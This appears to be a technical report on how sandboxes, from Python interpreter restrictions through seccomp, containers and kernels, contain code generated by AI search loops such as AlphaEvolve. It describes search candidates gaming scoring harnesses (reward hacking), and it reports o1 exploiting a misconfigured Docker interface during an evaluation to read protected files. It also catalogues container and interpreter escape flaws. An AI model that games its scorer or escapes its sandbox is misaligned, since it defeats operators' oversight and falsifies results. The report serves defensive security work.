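# How well sandboxes contain code written by AI search processes

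## What is being contained, and what kinds of boundary contain it?

A code search loop repeatedly generates programs, runs and scores them, and uses the results to generate more. In most current loops, a large language model writes the programs. Researchers and companies use these loops to look for faster algorithms, better mathematical constructions and more efficient processor code, and a single run can execute thousands of programs that nobody has read. Operators therefore try to run the programs in a sandbox, an environment meant to limit what code inside it can read, change or reach. Each program that a loop submits for scoring is a candidate. The evaluation harness is the code and infrastructure that run, check and score candidates.

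### One turn of the loop

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, is a well-documented example. According to *AlphaEvolve* (2025), by Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, a person starts by supplying a working program, with comment markers around the parts that may change, and a scoring function named `evaluate`. The system then repeats the same steps:

1. It draws a parent program from a database of earlier candidates, plus a few others as inspiration.
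2. It builds a prompt from these programs and their scores.
3. A language model replies with a diff, a list of passages to find and the text that should replace them.
4. The system applies the diff to the parent, which gives a new candidate.
5. An evaluator executes the candidate and returns one or more numbers.
6. A promising candidate goes into the database with its scores, and a later turn may draw it as a parent.

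The scoring function is often short. For a problem about large graphs, it calls the evolved code to produce a graph, checks that the graph has the required property and returns its size. Other evaluators train a machine-learning model, and Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to use on the order of 100 compute-hours to evaluate one candidate. AlphaEvolve can run easy tests first and run the more compute-intensive tests only on the better candidates. This saves compute but does little for containment, since a candidate that fails the first test has already run.

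Candidates also need computing resources. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. They usually evolved a program that searches for a mathematical object, rather than the object itself. The program runs for a fixed time, say 100 seconds, and may go through millions of possibilities. Such a program has a legitimate use for processor time, memory and numerical libraries, and a sandbox that withholds them would rule out many of the programs the search is meant to find.

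Loops differ in how strongly they favour winners. ShinkaEvolve, an open-source loop from the company Sakana AI, offers a rule that Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, write as

$$p_i = \frac{r_i^{-\alpha}}{\sum_j r_j^{-\alpha}}$$

where $p_i$ is the chance of drawing program $i$ as a parent, $r_i$ is its rank by score (1 for the best) and $\alpha$ sets how greedy the search is. At $\alpha = 0$ every program has an equal chance. At $\alpha = 1$, with ten programs, the best one gets about 34% of the draws and the worst about 3%. Only the score enters the formula, and how the program earned it does not.

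AI search processes can quickly produce large numbers of programs. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, collected 10,672 distinct programs from 121 runs of four open frameworks, each only 100 iterations long. Google now sells AlphaEvolve as a cloud service that allows up to 100,000 programs per experiment, with up to 30 in progress at once, according to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* reports that the payments company Klarna explored roughly 6,000 candidates in three weeks, or close to 300 a day, which is more than a team would plausibly review by hand.

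In the commercial version, Google does not run any of this code. Its service supplies the language models, the program database and the component that builds prompts. The customer is responsible for the evaluator, according to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* states, "You own the evaluator's networking, security, and access controls."

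Customers can build very different setups. The same page lists the controller's own process as a suitable place to run the evaluator for simple calculations. Google's introductory tutorial runs candidates on the user's own machine in what it calls a local `exec()` sandbox. `exec` is Python's built-in function for running text as code inside the process that calls it. By contrast, Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve for HPC use cases* describes a version for large computing jobs that runs each evaluation as a separate, short-lived job in a container on a virtual machine.

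The tutorial also states that the model "cannot change how a candidate is scored", because the scoring code lies outside the markers. The markers do prevent the model from editing the scoring code's text, but they don't limit what the code the model writes does when it runs.

### What the generated code can touch

A candidate in an evolutionary search typically needs very little access. The harness calls a function with some inputs and takes back a value. The function doesn't need a network connection or a password, though both may be available to it. In Google's tutorial, for example, the user logs in to Google Cloud on the same machine that runs the candidates.

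An agent with a shell is a language model that issues commands to an operating system, reads the output and decides what to do next. It usually has to edit files and start other programs to do its job. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) lists what is at stake: the filesystem, the processes, the network and any credentials within reach. Operators often open paths through the boundary on purpose. NVIDIA's documentation for one set of agent evaluations describes giving each problem its own container, then connecting that container to services on the host, such as the model server.

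Reinforcement learning on coding tasks trains a model by running the code it writes and using the score as a reward. The code may be a single function or a whole shell session, so its access can match either of the cases above. The infrastructure tends to support a wide range of languages and tasks. For example, a ByteDance sandbox runs about twenty languages and includes automatic judges for training and evaluation datasets, according to its documentation as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms.

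Reinforcement learning is distinct because a false score changes the model's weights and makes similar code more likely on other tasks. In an evolutionary search, a false score is attached to a program in a database, and an operator who notices it can delete the program and its descendants. The categories overlap in practice, since an agent with a shell can serve as the program-writing step of a search.

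### The boundaries, from the inside out

One way to compare boundaries is by the size of their trusted computing base, which is all the software and hardware that must work correctly for the boundary to hold. A single flaw in it may let code through. A small trusted computing base can still have flaws, but it has fewer places for them and leaves reviewers less to check.

The innermost option restricts the interpreter, for instance by blocking certain Python functions before the candidate runs. WebAssembly is a portable instruction format whose programs can use only their own memory and the functions the host provides. Operating system mechanisms sit further out. A program opens files, starts processes and sends data through system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Seccomp, a Linux feature, restricts which of these calls a process may make. A container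 is a group of processes that has its own view of files, processes and network but shares the host's kernel.

A user-space kernel such as gVisor goes further. According to the newsletter The Code, gVisor intercepts a program's system calls, handles them in an ordinary process and filters that process's access to the host. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, and hardware virtualisation separates it from the host. The network boundary is the outermost one. It limits egress, which is outbound network access from the sandbox, either directly or through another service.

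| Boundary | What it limits | What must work correctly for it to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreter restrictions | Language features and modules the candidate can use | The restrictions themselves, the interpreter, and every library the candidate can call |
| WebAssembly | Memory and host functions the candidate can use | The WebAssembly runtime, including its compiler, and every function the host hands over |
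| System-call filter (seccomp) | Requests a process can make to the kernel | The filter's rules and the kernel code behind every permitted call |
| Container | The view of files, processes and network | The host kernel, the software that starts the container, and its configuration |
| User-space kernel (gVisor) | Direct contact with the host kernel | The user-space kernel and the part of the host kernel it still uses |
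| MicroVM | Contact with the host, except through virtual hardware | The virtualisation software, the host kernel's support for it, and the processor's virtualisation features |
| Network boundary | Egress | The network rules and every service that remains reachable |

The boundary in every row also depends on the processor and on whatever lies beneath it. A WebAssembly runtime, for example, runs as a process on an operating system.

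Strictly speaking, only interpreter restrictions and WebAssembly runtimes are language-level sandboxes, because the language's own interpreter, compiler or runtime enforces them. The operating-system layers matter here because operators normally run language-level sandboxes inside them, and because these layers are sometimes the only containment. Restrictions inside a Python interpreter do not contain compiled code, and AlphaEvolve can evolve code in any language. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), for example, describes a loop that compiles each candidate before scoring it.

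Services that run strangers' code often nest one boundary inside another. The Go Playground, a public website that runs code from its visitors, uses gVisor inside a Docker container on virtual machines, according to the Go project's *Go Playground Sandbox Backend*. Tools for AI research often have fewer layers by default. NVIDIA's *Sandbox for code execution* describes a pipeline that runs model-written code in a local Docker container by default. It warns that this is "not fully secure" and strongly encourages users to set up a virtual machine with no external network access unless the code needs it.

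The argument for nesting is older than these systems. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) checked the main virtualisation and sandboxing products of the time and found that each had had a critical vulnerability in the previous two years. They proposed combining dissimilar mechanisms, so that a flaw in one would not compromise the whole. Even different kinds of mechanism can share a weakness. For example, a system-call filter and a container both depend on the host kernel, so a kernel flaw that a permitted call can trigger may defeat both.

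### Escapes and harness exploits

An escape happens when sandboxed code reaches something the sandbox was meant to keep out of reach. For example, CVE-2024-21626 (a CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities) allowed escapes from containers. The flaw was in runc, a widely used program for starting containers. According to Rashidi, runc leaked a file descriptor, a handle to a directory on the host, and a crafted container could use it to reach the host's files. The flaw became public in January 2024 with a severity rating of 8.6 out of 10, and runc's maintainers fixed it in version 1.1.12.

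A harness exploit gets a high score by defeating the scoring procedure instead of doing the task, whether or not the code also escapes the sandbox. It is one form of reward hacking, the broader term for earning reward in a way the designer did not intend. Georgiev and colleagues encountered it in their mathematical work and called it a "cheating phenomenon". Some of their problems require a condition to hold everywhere, such as a function staying positive. A computer cannot test infinitely many points, so a verifier may test a finite number of them, and the search found ways to pass such approximate checks without solving the problem.

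This can happen without anything leaving the sandbox. The candidate can return numbers through the channel meant for them, so running it in a microVM would make no difference. Babcock and colleagues made a similar point about an air gap, or physical disconnection from the internet, which they said does "nothing to protect the integrity of tests being performed".

The two failures can also occur together. Suppose the harness keeps its answer key in a file that the sandbox is supposed to hide. A candidate that reads the file has escaped, and if it then copies the answers, it has also exploited the harness. If the candidate and the scorer share one process with no boundary between them, the candidate may be able to interfere with the scorer without escaping.

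### Why search finds flaws without intent

All of this can happen without any intent to cheat. Suppose, for illustration, that one candidate in 5,000 triggers some flaw in the scorer by accident, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is about 70% over 6,000 candidates, roughly the number Klarna explored, and close to certain over 100,000. A human tester who hit the same flaw would probably report a bug, but a search loop ranks the candidate highly, draws it more often as a parent and places its code in later prompts as an example of success. The model then writes variations on that code, which pass the exploit on to later candidates.

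Some designs would slow this down. ShinkaEvolve divides its programs into separate populations, or islands, and does not let the best program on an island migrate to another. But the rule is meant to preserve variety, and a program with a falsely high score can still be used to produce new programs on its own island.

The problem can also arise without evolution. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested a method that asks a model for many independent programs, runs them all and keeps the best. With a budget of $20 per problem, it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of nine mathematical problems. This method would also select a program with a falsely high score, although that program would not influence later ones.

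Milder evidence also suggests that search optimizes the score rather than the task. Pelleriti and colleagues took 30 combinations of search run and programming-contest problem and rescored the successive best programs on tests the search had not used. Two of the four frameworks had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's public score rose while its rating on the hidden tests fell by 1,610 points. The sample is small. Overfitting is also not quite a harness exploit, since the programs do attempt the task, but both arise from the same pressure to raise the score.

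An ordinary search, with no attacker involved, probably puts the most pressure on the scorer and the resource limits, because selection favours only behaviour that raises the score. A candidate that gets more computing time than its allotment may well score higher, and so may one that alters the scorer's data. A candidate that happens to write a file outside its own directory doesn't score higher for it, so selection doesn't favour repeating the accident.

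## Why do restrictions inside the Python interpreter keep failing?

The innermost boundary, inside the Python interpreter, adds the least overhead. If restrictions there can keep a candidate away from files, the network and the scoring code, a harness written in Python can call the candidate as an ordinary function, without starting a second process or copying data back and forth. Python developers have tried to build such restrictions for more than twenty years. Two of the best-known attempts ended when the people responsible for them declared them unsafe. A third, RestrictedPython, is still in use and still receives fixes for serious flaws.

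### How restricted Python works

RestrictedPython comes from Zope, a web application server whose users can add scripts through a browser. RestrictedPython's documentation describes a way of defining a safe subset of the language. In outline, it works like this:

1. A replacement for Python's `compile` function parses the source code and rejects constructs outside the subset.
2. It rewrites the rest, so that an operation such as reading an attribute (a named part of an object) becomes a call to a guard, a function that can refuse.
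3. The application runs the result with a reduced set of built-in functions. Libraries that the application has not listed are generally out of reach.

The documentation warns that the compile step alone is not a sufficient sandbox, since the compiled code could still call any library. The application has to supply the guards and choose the built-ins, so two deployments of the same version can differ a good deal in what they expose.

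### Why guards leak

Python objects hold references to one another. A function refers to the variables of the module that defines it, and an object refers to its class. Running code has a stack frame, which holds its variables and a link to the code that called it. Debuggers and many libraries depend on following these references.

Suppose an application hides `open`, the built-in function that opens files, from restricted code. The function stays in memory because the rest of the application needs it, and other objects still refer to it. If the restricted code can follow references from an object it holds to one of those objects, it can call `open`. The designer has to find and block every such path, because missing one lets an attacker get around the restriction.

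Guards also cover only code that the special compiler has rewritten. CPython, the standard Python interpreter, is written in C, and its built-in functions follow references directly. When restricted code calls a permitted function to look something up, the lookup may bypass the guards.

A bug in CPython itself can also defeat the guards, even if they are complete. Stinner (2013), in *The pysandbox project is broken*, counted more than 126,000 lines of C in two of CPython's source directories. Code restricted to a tiny part of the language can still reach a lot of C. In a message that D'Aprano (2016) quotes in *Challenge*, Stinner noted that access to the ordinary string type alone brings in about 20,000 lines.

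Libraries further enlarge the trusted computing base. Cappos, Dadgar and colleagues (2010) observed in *Retaining Sandbox Containment Despite Bugs in Privileged Memory-Safe Code* that a sandbox's standard libraries are hard to secure because they often perform low-level operations that the sandbox forbids to other code. The numerical libraries that mathematical candidates use raise the same problem because they run mostly as compiled code.

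### The withdrawal of rexec and Bastion

Python once shipped with its own restricted mode. The Python documentation's *Restricted Execution* describes a "padded cell" that trusted code sets up for untrusted code to run in. The rexec module built the cell, and the Bastion module gave the untrusted code limited access to particular objects. According to the documentation, one intended use was Grail, a web browser that accepted small Python programs from anywhere on the internet.

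Even if rexec had worked as designed, it would have suited a code search loop badly. By default, it let untrusted code open any file for reading and forbade only writing, according to the Python documentation's *rexec*. It also did not limit memory or processor time.

Python 2.2 broke rexec, Python's restricted execution module, by introducing "new-style" classes, which removed a division between built-in types and classes that programmers define. In December 2002, developers were discussing a possible hole in rexec when Guido van Rossum, Python's creator, proposed removing the whole feature. Van Rossum (2002), in *known obvious thing or bug (rexec)?*, wrote that it was "never going to be safe", and feared that someone would trust it with real data. Another developer replied that the trouble came from one unusually large change and would fade as the language matured. Van Rossum disagreed,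 writing that "every change is a potential security hole." He thought Python's core would never change slowly enough for security fixes to keep pace with new code.

Three weeks later, van Rossum announced that Python 2.2.3 and 2.3 would disable the rexec and Bastion modules because nobody had the resources to repair them. In *Deleting rexec.py and Bastion.py*, van Rossum (2003) called the new holes "big enough to drive an airplane carrier through" and said older versions also had known problems. Hylton (2003), in *rexec.py unuseable*, explained that the holes arose because developers had designed the newer features without taking rexec into account.

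The withdrawal also affected PostgreSQL, a database system that had relied on restricted mode to let users write database functions in Python. In the thread preserved as van Rossum, Lane and Reifschneider (2003), *Expect problems with PL/Python and Python version 2.2.3+ & 2.3+*, Tom Lane saw two options: reclassify the Python feature as untrusted, or remove it. If it were untrusted, only administrators could create Python functions, but those functions would run without restricted mode's limits.

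In 2009 a developer known as Tav tried to revive restricted mode with a six-line patch that was supposed to close the two remaining holes. In the discussion that van Rossum (2009) started, Benjamin Peterson doubted that anyone could maintain the guards as the language evolved, and pointed out that ordinary Python code can easily crash the interpreter. Van Rossum was more relaxed this time, but only because Tav wanted to run the code on Google's App Engine, whose own sandbox would limit the damage if the new barrier failed. Tav later challenged Python's developers to break a sandbox built on the same ideas, and by Stinner's account they quickly did.

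### Why Victor Stinner abandoned pysandbox

Stinner, a Python core developer, still thought the idea was promising, so he added more protections and released the result as pysandbox in June 2010. The first vulnerability was found three months later, and another just after the first was fixed. Both let restricted code change the table of built-in functions that the sandbox relied on. More were found seven months after that. In 2013, a security challenge exposed two more in less than a day. One revealed file contents through error messages, and the other let restricted code use an error report to reach the trusted side of the program. Version 1.5.1 fixed both.

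The error-message flaw convinced Stinner that the design was wrong. Blocking the functions that open files was not enough if an unrelated function could reveal a file's contents as a side effect. All of CPython was inside the trusted computing base, so a single bug anywhere in it could undo the sandbox.

Stinner's other reason was that pysandbox had become unusable. Each fix removed something that ordinary programs need, and by the end restricted code could not even delete an entry from a dictionary, one of Python's basic data structures. Stinner judged it impractical for anything much more complex than simple arithmetic, and most candidates are far more complex.

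Time limits also failed. Stinner had removed pysandbox's timeout because it could not reliably interrupt long-running functions written in C. A code search loop would tend to select programs that overrun the limit, since extra computing time can raise a score. Stinner later began a redesign that ran untrusted code in a separate process, where limits on time and memory are easier to set, but it had to convert every object to plain data before passing it between processes.

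Stinner's final advice was to put the whole Python process inside an external sandbox. The notice on the pysandbox page reads, "run python in a sandbox, not the opposite!" Nick Coghlan, another core developer, recalled that Stinner had started the project to prove the doubters wrong, and in the same thread applauded the decision to publish the failure (Coghlan, 2013).

Josiah Carlson, a critic in the thread, agreed that pysandbox was broken but disagreed about why. He blamed Stinner's approach of removing dangerous parts from a complete Python, which he called a game of whack-a-mole. He thought a better design would start from nothing and expose only what was known to be safe. He expected that anyone who did this would more or less end up writing a new runtime, and suggested compiling Python to another language instead. Python compiled to WebAssembly is a current version of that idea.

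### RestrictedPython's record

RestrictedPython offers a partial test of Carlson's argument, since it allows only listed libraries and approved language features. GCVE's *Restrictedpython*, a page in a public vulnerability catalogue, lists six numbered flaws between July 2023 and September 2026. All six were failures of RestrictedPython's own restrictions. The severity scores below, out of 10, come from that page, except for the first flaw's score, which comes from MITRE's *RestrictedPython vulnerable to arbitrary code execution via stack frame sandbox escape* (2023), and the third's, which comes from OSV's *CVE-2024-47532* (2024).

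| Flaw | Published | Class of flaw | Severity | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-37271 | July 2023 | Unguarded access to stack frames | 8.4 (high) | 5.3 and 6.1 |
| CVE-2023-41039 | August 2023 | String formatting bypasses the guards | 8.3 (high) | 5.4 and 6.2 |
| CVE-2024-47532 | September 2024 | Information leak through error objects and the `string` module | 8.7 (high) | 7.3 |
| CVE-2025-22153 | January 2025 | Type confusion in CPython | 7.9 (high) | 8.0 |
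| CVE-2026-55830 | July 2026 | Restricted code can replace the guards with its own variables | 8.3 (high) | 8.3 |
| CVE-2026-76825 | September 2026 | String formatting bypasses the guards | 8.4 (high) | 8.4 |

The list is not complete. RestrictedPython's change log, *Changes*, also mentions a "potential breakout capability" in the attribute guard the project supplies. Version 7.2 fixed the flaw in August 2024, and the change log lists no CVE number for it.

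String formatting accounts for two of the six flaws, and the 2024 leak also involved the `string` module. Formatting fills values into a text template, which can also refer to parts of an object. Python looks up those parts internally, without calling the guards. All versions of RestrictedPython known in August 2023 had this problem. The 2026 flaw affected only applications whose own policy gave restricted code the standard library's formatting class, but in those applications it could lead to file access and code execution.

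Other projects have made the same mistake. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2075* (2026) reports that Zope's AccessControl package had made one formatting method safe and blocked a second, but had missed a third. It rates the resulting leak 6.8, or medium. Formatting is hard to give up because ordinary programs use it all the time.

Two more of the flaws support van Rossum's remark about change. In November 2022, RestrictedPython 6.0 began to allow a new form of error handling introduced in Python 3.11. That feature contained a type confusion, a bug in which the interpreter treats one kind of object as another. RestrictedPython's maintainers thought the bug should be fixed in Python, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1874* (2026), and removed the feature from their subset in the meantime. Python 3.13.2 no longer has the bug, according to Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-22153* (2025).

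The July 2026 flaw was an oversight in how RestrictedPython checks the names of function arguments. RestrictedPython doesn't let restricted code name an argument after one of the guards, because the argument would then replace the guard. The check covered every kind of argument except positional-only ones, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-55830* (2026). Python added positional-only arguments in 2019, so the gap may have existed for more than six years.

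Serious flaws got through, but probably not because the maintainers were careless. The change log shows that they examined new Python versions for security implications. In 2019 they even stopped allowing the harmless-looking `...` statement because its implications were "not 100 % clear", and they allowed it again only in May 2026. They appear to have done much of the work that van Rossum considered too demanding for Python's core team.

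Carlson was right that an allowlist is the better starting point, but it is safe only if everything on it is safe. Any allowlist would include strings, for example, but their formatting features proved unsafe. Six flaws are too few to show whether the rate is rising or falling, and a cluster of reports may partly reflect more people looking. They do show that new flaws keep appearing even in a mature project that allows only a small, carefully chosen subset of Python. An operator should assume that the current version contains others.

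The severity scores vary with the source and the version of the scoring system. GitLab's advisory database rates the stack-frame flaw 9.9, against 8.4 in the official record, because GitLab assumes an easier attack and a greater effect on the system's availability. OSV's *PYSEC-2024-186* (2024) rates the 2024 leak 6.5 under an older version of the scoring system, against 8.7 under the newer one. Three of the six scores, those for the August 2023, January 2025 and July 2026 flaws, are probably too low for a code search loop. They are based on the assumption that an attacker must already have high privileges to submit code, but a candidate needs none because the harness runs whatever the model writes.

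### Whether the problem is peculiar to Python

Python is especially hard to restrict because it lets programs inspect so much of themselves, but languages with stricter rules have had similar trouble. Java's designers planned for untrusted code from the start, and its Security Manager checked whether the code behind a sensitive operation had permission to perform it. In 2002 van Rossum cited Java as a system that had received far more scrutiny than Python and still had holes. In 2013 Coghlan pointed to "the many JVM vulnerabilities" (flaws in the program that runs Java code) and thought that even Lua, a much smaller language, was hard to secure inside a shared process.

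Java's developers deprecated the Security Manager in Java 17 (2021) and permanently disabled it in Java 24 (2025). Their decision is weaker evidence than a series of escapes, because few programs still used the feature and the work of maintaining it was a large part of the case against it.

The history of vm2, a library for running untrusted JavaScript, is closer to Python's. It works inside Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, and wraps the objects that pass between trusted and untrusted code. After a run of critical escapes, its maintainers discontinued it in July 2023 because they thought one of them was impossible to fix. They have since resumed releases. Like RestrictedPython, vm2 had to control every reference between two bodies of code that shared one process, in a language that kept gaining features.

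### Interpreters inside AI agent frameworks

Agent frameworks have brought back restrictions inside the interpreter because the most convenient place to run Python written by an agent is an interpreter within the framework's own process. Hugging Face's smolagents library includes one that works through the program's syntax tree and checks operations as it goes. CVE-2025-5120, a critical flaw published in July 2025, allowed code to escape that interpreter and run on the host. Version 1.17.0 of smolagents fixed the flaw.

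A similar library, asteval, evaluates Python expressions inside the program that uses it. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1195* (2026) describes a flaw, rated 8.4, that let anyone who controlled the input run arbitrary Python code. String formatting was again the cause, and version 1.0.6 fixed it.

LangChain, a widely used framework for building applications on language models, had a related weakness (CVE-2026-40087) in its prompt templates, which use the same formatting feature. One template class checked for attempts to reach inside objects, but some others did not, according to Corgea's *LangChain has incomplete f-string validation in prompt templates*. The developers evidently knew of the danger, since one class had the check. This was not an escape, because no interpreter was involved.

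### What the restrictions are good for

These flaws do not contradict what RestrictedPython's maintainers claim for it. The project's front page states that RestrictedPython "is not a sandbox system or a secured environment". The maintainers describe it as a tool for defining a subset of Python, and their documentation recommends further protective measures around the application and the server. Under the heading "Use a Sandbox as an Accessory", the Python Wiki's *Sandboxed Python* suggests the package for cases where the untrusted code has a strictly defined function.

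In its usual setting, the package also handles little hostile code. Plone's *Sandboxing and RestrictedPython* explains that Plone, a content management system built on Zope, applies restricted mode to scripts that people add through the management interface. Zope's developers noted that exploiting one flaw, since fixed, would require enough privileges to add or edit code there. According to NVD's *CVE-2023-37271 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, opening that interface to untrusted users is a non-default setup and "likely to be extremely rare". The official record for the same flaw includes a November 2024 assessment that lists no exploitation.

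A code search loop cannot rely on its code coming from trusted authors. Code that escapes a restriction inside the interpreter often reaches the harness first, including the test data, the timer and the variable that holds the score. A leak that hardly matters in a company's content management system could therefore be enough to produce a false result.

A filter is still useful against ordinary mistakes. It can reject a candidate program before it runs if the code imports a networking library or tries to write a file. The syntax checks that Google recommends for AlphaEvolve can also catch some bad programs at this stage. But the filter should have another boundary behind it. PyPy, an alternative Python interpreter, documents a design in which untrusted code can run any Python in a separate process, while an outer program controls all input and output. Escaping the Python language therefore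 doesn't, by itself, get the code past the outer program.

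## What do system-call filters, containers and microVMs add?

Stinner advised putting the whole Python process inside an external sandbox, which relies on the operating system to contain the code. This helps with compiled code, which bypasses Python's guards but still needs system calls that the kernel can refuse. But the kernel then becomes part of the trusted computing base, and Linux, at around 40 million lines, is far larger than the interpreter code that worried Stinner. Most of those lines are drivers that a given machine never loads, but the part an ordinary program can reach is still very large.

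### How seccomp filters system calls

Seccomp checks system calls in four steps:

1. Before the candidate runs, the harness or the container software gives the kernel a small filter program.
2. Whenever the candidate makes a system call, the kernel runs the filter first. The filter receives the number that identifies the call, along with the call's arguments, also as plain numbers.
3. The filter returns a verdict. The kernel then carries out the call, returns an error or kills the process.
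4. The candidate cannot remove the filter, and every process it starts inherits it.

The first version of seccomp, Linux's system-call filter, dates from 2005 and allowed only four calls, which let a program read and write files it already had open and then exit. A Python program would soon fail under that policy because it keeps asking the kernel for more memory. Since 2012, operators have been able to write their own policies. Docker, the best-known tool for running containers, by default blocks about 44 of more than 300 calls, because its developers wanted almost any ordinary program to work.

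A system-call filter can read only the numbers passed in a call. When a program opens a file, it passes the memory address of the file's name, and the filter cannot read the name stored there. A filter can therefore block programs from opening any files, but allowing one directory and forbidding another requires a different mechanism.

The filter also has no control over a call after allowing it. The kernel code that handles the call runs with full privileges, and a bug there can give the caller control of the machine. The number of blocked calls is therefore a poor measure of safety, because a policy that blocks 200 calls may still leave a good deal of kernel code within reach.

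Numerical Python code needs a fairly loose system-call policy. Importing NumPy, the usual library for numerical arrays, opens many files, loads compiled code into memory and may start several threads. A candidate that trains a model also has to communicate with a graphics processor (GPU) driver, mostly through `ioctl`, a single system call that carries many device-specific commands.

An operator can tighten the policy by loading Python and its libraries first, then installing a stricter filter just before the candidate's code starts. This suits a candidate that only computes and returns a value. It fails if the candidate imports another library partway through, and it does little for an agent with a shell, which has to open files and start programs.

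### What a container is made of

A container combines three features of the Linux kernel, usually with a seccomp filter on top.

Namespaces control what a process can see. A process in its own mount namespace sees its own set of files, and one in its own network namespace sees its own network connections. Other namespaces cover running processes and users. A user namespace can make a process root (the administrator account, with full privileges) inside the container while the host treats it as an ordinary user. Docker leaves user namespaces off by default, so root inside a Docker container is usually also root on the host, with some privileges removed.

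Linux divides the root user's powers into about 40 separate permissions, called capabilities. One allows a process to change network settings, and another allows it to load code into the kernel. Docker lets a container keep 14 of them by default. Anthropic's guide to deploying its coding agent recommends dropping capabilities, among several ways to harden a container.

Control groups limit how much memory and processor time a set of processes can use, and how many processes it can contain. They may be the most useful of the three features for an ordinary code search loop, because selection puts pressure on resource limits. The kernel can stop a process at almost any point, whatever language its code was written in, which pysandbox's timeout cannot do. But a control group limits only the rate of processor use, so the harness still needs its own clock and has to kill the whole group at the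 deadline, including any processes the candidate has started.

All of these features depend on records kept by one kernel, which every container on the machine shares. A candidate that takes control of that kernel can change those records. Red Hat (2026) makes this point about OpenShell, a tool for sandboxing AI agents whose supervisor and network proxy run on the same kernel as the agent. An attack on the kernel could therefore corrupt the software that enforces the rules as well as bypass it.

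### Escapes through misconfiguration

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for escapes and cites surveys that list more than 200 weaknesses in container systems. The public cases fall into three groups, depending on whether the fault was in the operator's settings, the container runtime or the kernel.

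Docker's "privileged" setting gives a container every capability and access to the host's devices, which removes most of the isolation between container and host. People use it because some tools fail without it. Play with Docker, a public training website, gave visitors privileged containers. Researchers at the security company CyberArk escaped from one to the host and reported the problem in late 2018. The site's operators fixed it in January 2019.

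The Docker control socket causes similar trouble. Docker's main process runs as root and takes instructions through this socket, or through a network port if an operator opens one. Whoever can send it instructions effectively has root on the host. Operators sometimes pass the socket into a container because the software inside needs to start its own containers, as coding agents often do.

Marchand and colleagues report that during a security exercise in 2024, OpenAI's o1 model scanned the network, found a misconfigured Docker interface on the evaluation host, and used it to start containers and read protected files.

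Neither case has a severity score, because catalogues generally score software flaws, not setup mistakes. But a vendor can build the same mistake into its product. Docker Desktop, the version of Docker for personal computers, let containers reach the control interface without a password, whatever the user's settings. Docker fixed this flaw, CVE-2025-9074, in August 2025.

### Flaws in the container runtime

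The runtime is the program that sets up a container and starts the code inside it. It usually runs as root and has to handle files that the container's contents may influence. Most container systems use a runtime called runc.

In February 2019, runc's maintainers disclosed a flaw that let code in a container overwrite the runc program on the host, and so run as root there. It affected people who started a container from a hostile image (the package of files a container starts from) or ran a new command in a container that hostile code had already altered. The second case matters for harnesses because many of them keep one container open and send it command after command. The leaked file descriptor of January 2024 was another runc flaw, with the same severity score.

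Three more runc flaws followed on 5 November 2025. *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (2025), by Aleksa Sarai, a SUSE engineer who helps maintain runc, describes them. All three let an attacker get around runc's protection of special files used to change kernel settings. Two were race conditions, in which an attacker changes something after runc checks it but before runc uses it. The third redirected runc's own writes and was a more sophisticated version of a 2019 flaw that the maintainers had only partly fixed. The maintainers had publicly discussed the possibility of such an attack and were working on a fuller fix when the new report arrived.

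Sarai notes that all three attacks need a container with custom mount settings, which control what files appear where. An agent that writes and builds its own Dockerfile, the recipe for a container image, can influence those settings. The three flaws therefore matter much more in an agentic loop than in a simple evolutionary one, where a candidate is only a Python function and can't change the settings.

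User namespaces block most or all of these attacks, and so does running the container's contents as an ordinary user. AppArmor and SELinux, two Linux features that restrict programs by label or profile, are less dependable here because the third flaw could prevent runc from applying those labels. The maintainers of LXC, an older container system, consider any container without a user namespace fundamentally insecure and do not treat escapes from one as security bugs.

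Each of the three flaws has a severity score of 7.3, but Sarai warns that this score is for runc alone, and that an analysis of Docker or Kubernetes (a system for running containers across many machines) would probably produce a much higher one. Sarai also calls the three bugs "very easy-to-make logic flaws" and found that two other runtimes, crun and youki, appeared to have similar ones.

The fix took more than 20 patches. Ubuntu's first update broke other things, so Ubuntu issued a correction on 24 November (*USN-7851-2*, 2025). Faulty updates like this give operators a reason to put off updating.

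### Flaws in the kernel

A kernel flaw can defeat even a correctly configured container with a bug-free runtime. To exploit the flaw, an attacker often needs only the ability to run an ordinary program, which every candidate has. Three cases show when a system-call filter helps.

The filter worked against CVE-2022-0185, a memory error in the code that handles filesystem mount options. An ordinary program could reach that code only by creating a user namespace, which Docker's default policy blocks. Kubernetes did not apply the policy unless an operator turned it on, so many of its users lacked the protection. User namespaces take away root's power over the host, but a program that can create its own gains access to kernel code it could not otherwise reach.

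Docker's default system-call filter gave little protection against Dirty Pipe (CVE-2022-0847), which Max Kellermann disclosed in March 2022, because programs could trigger the flaw through file and pipe operations that the filter permits. The flaw let a program change the kernel's in-memory copy of files it had permission only to read. The kernel keeps these copies in the page cache, which all the containers on a host share.

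Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), the most important case of 2026 so far, has a similar effect. It is a logic flaw in the Linux kernel's cryptographic interface that had been there since 2017. Theori, a security company, disclosed it on 29 April 2026. Its researcher Taeyang Lee found the flaw with AI-assisted analysis, according to the University of Toronto's *"Copy Fail" Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026). Borecraft (2026) reports that Theori's demonstration, a short Python program, worked unchanged on four major Linux distributions, and that the flaw crosses container boundaries because containers share the page cache.

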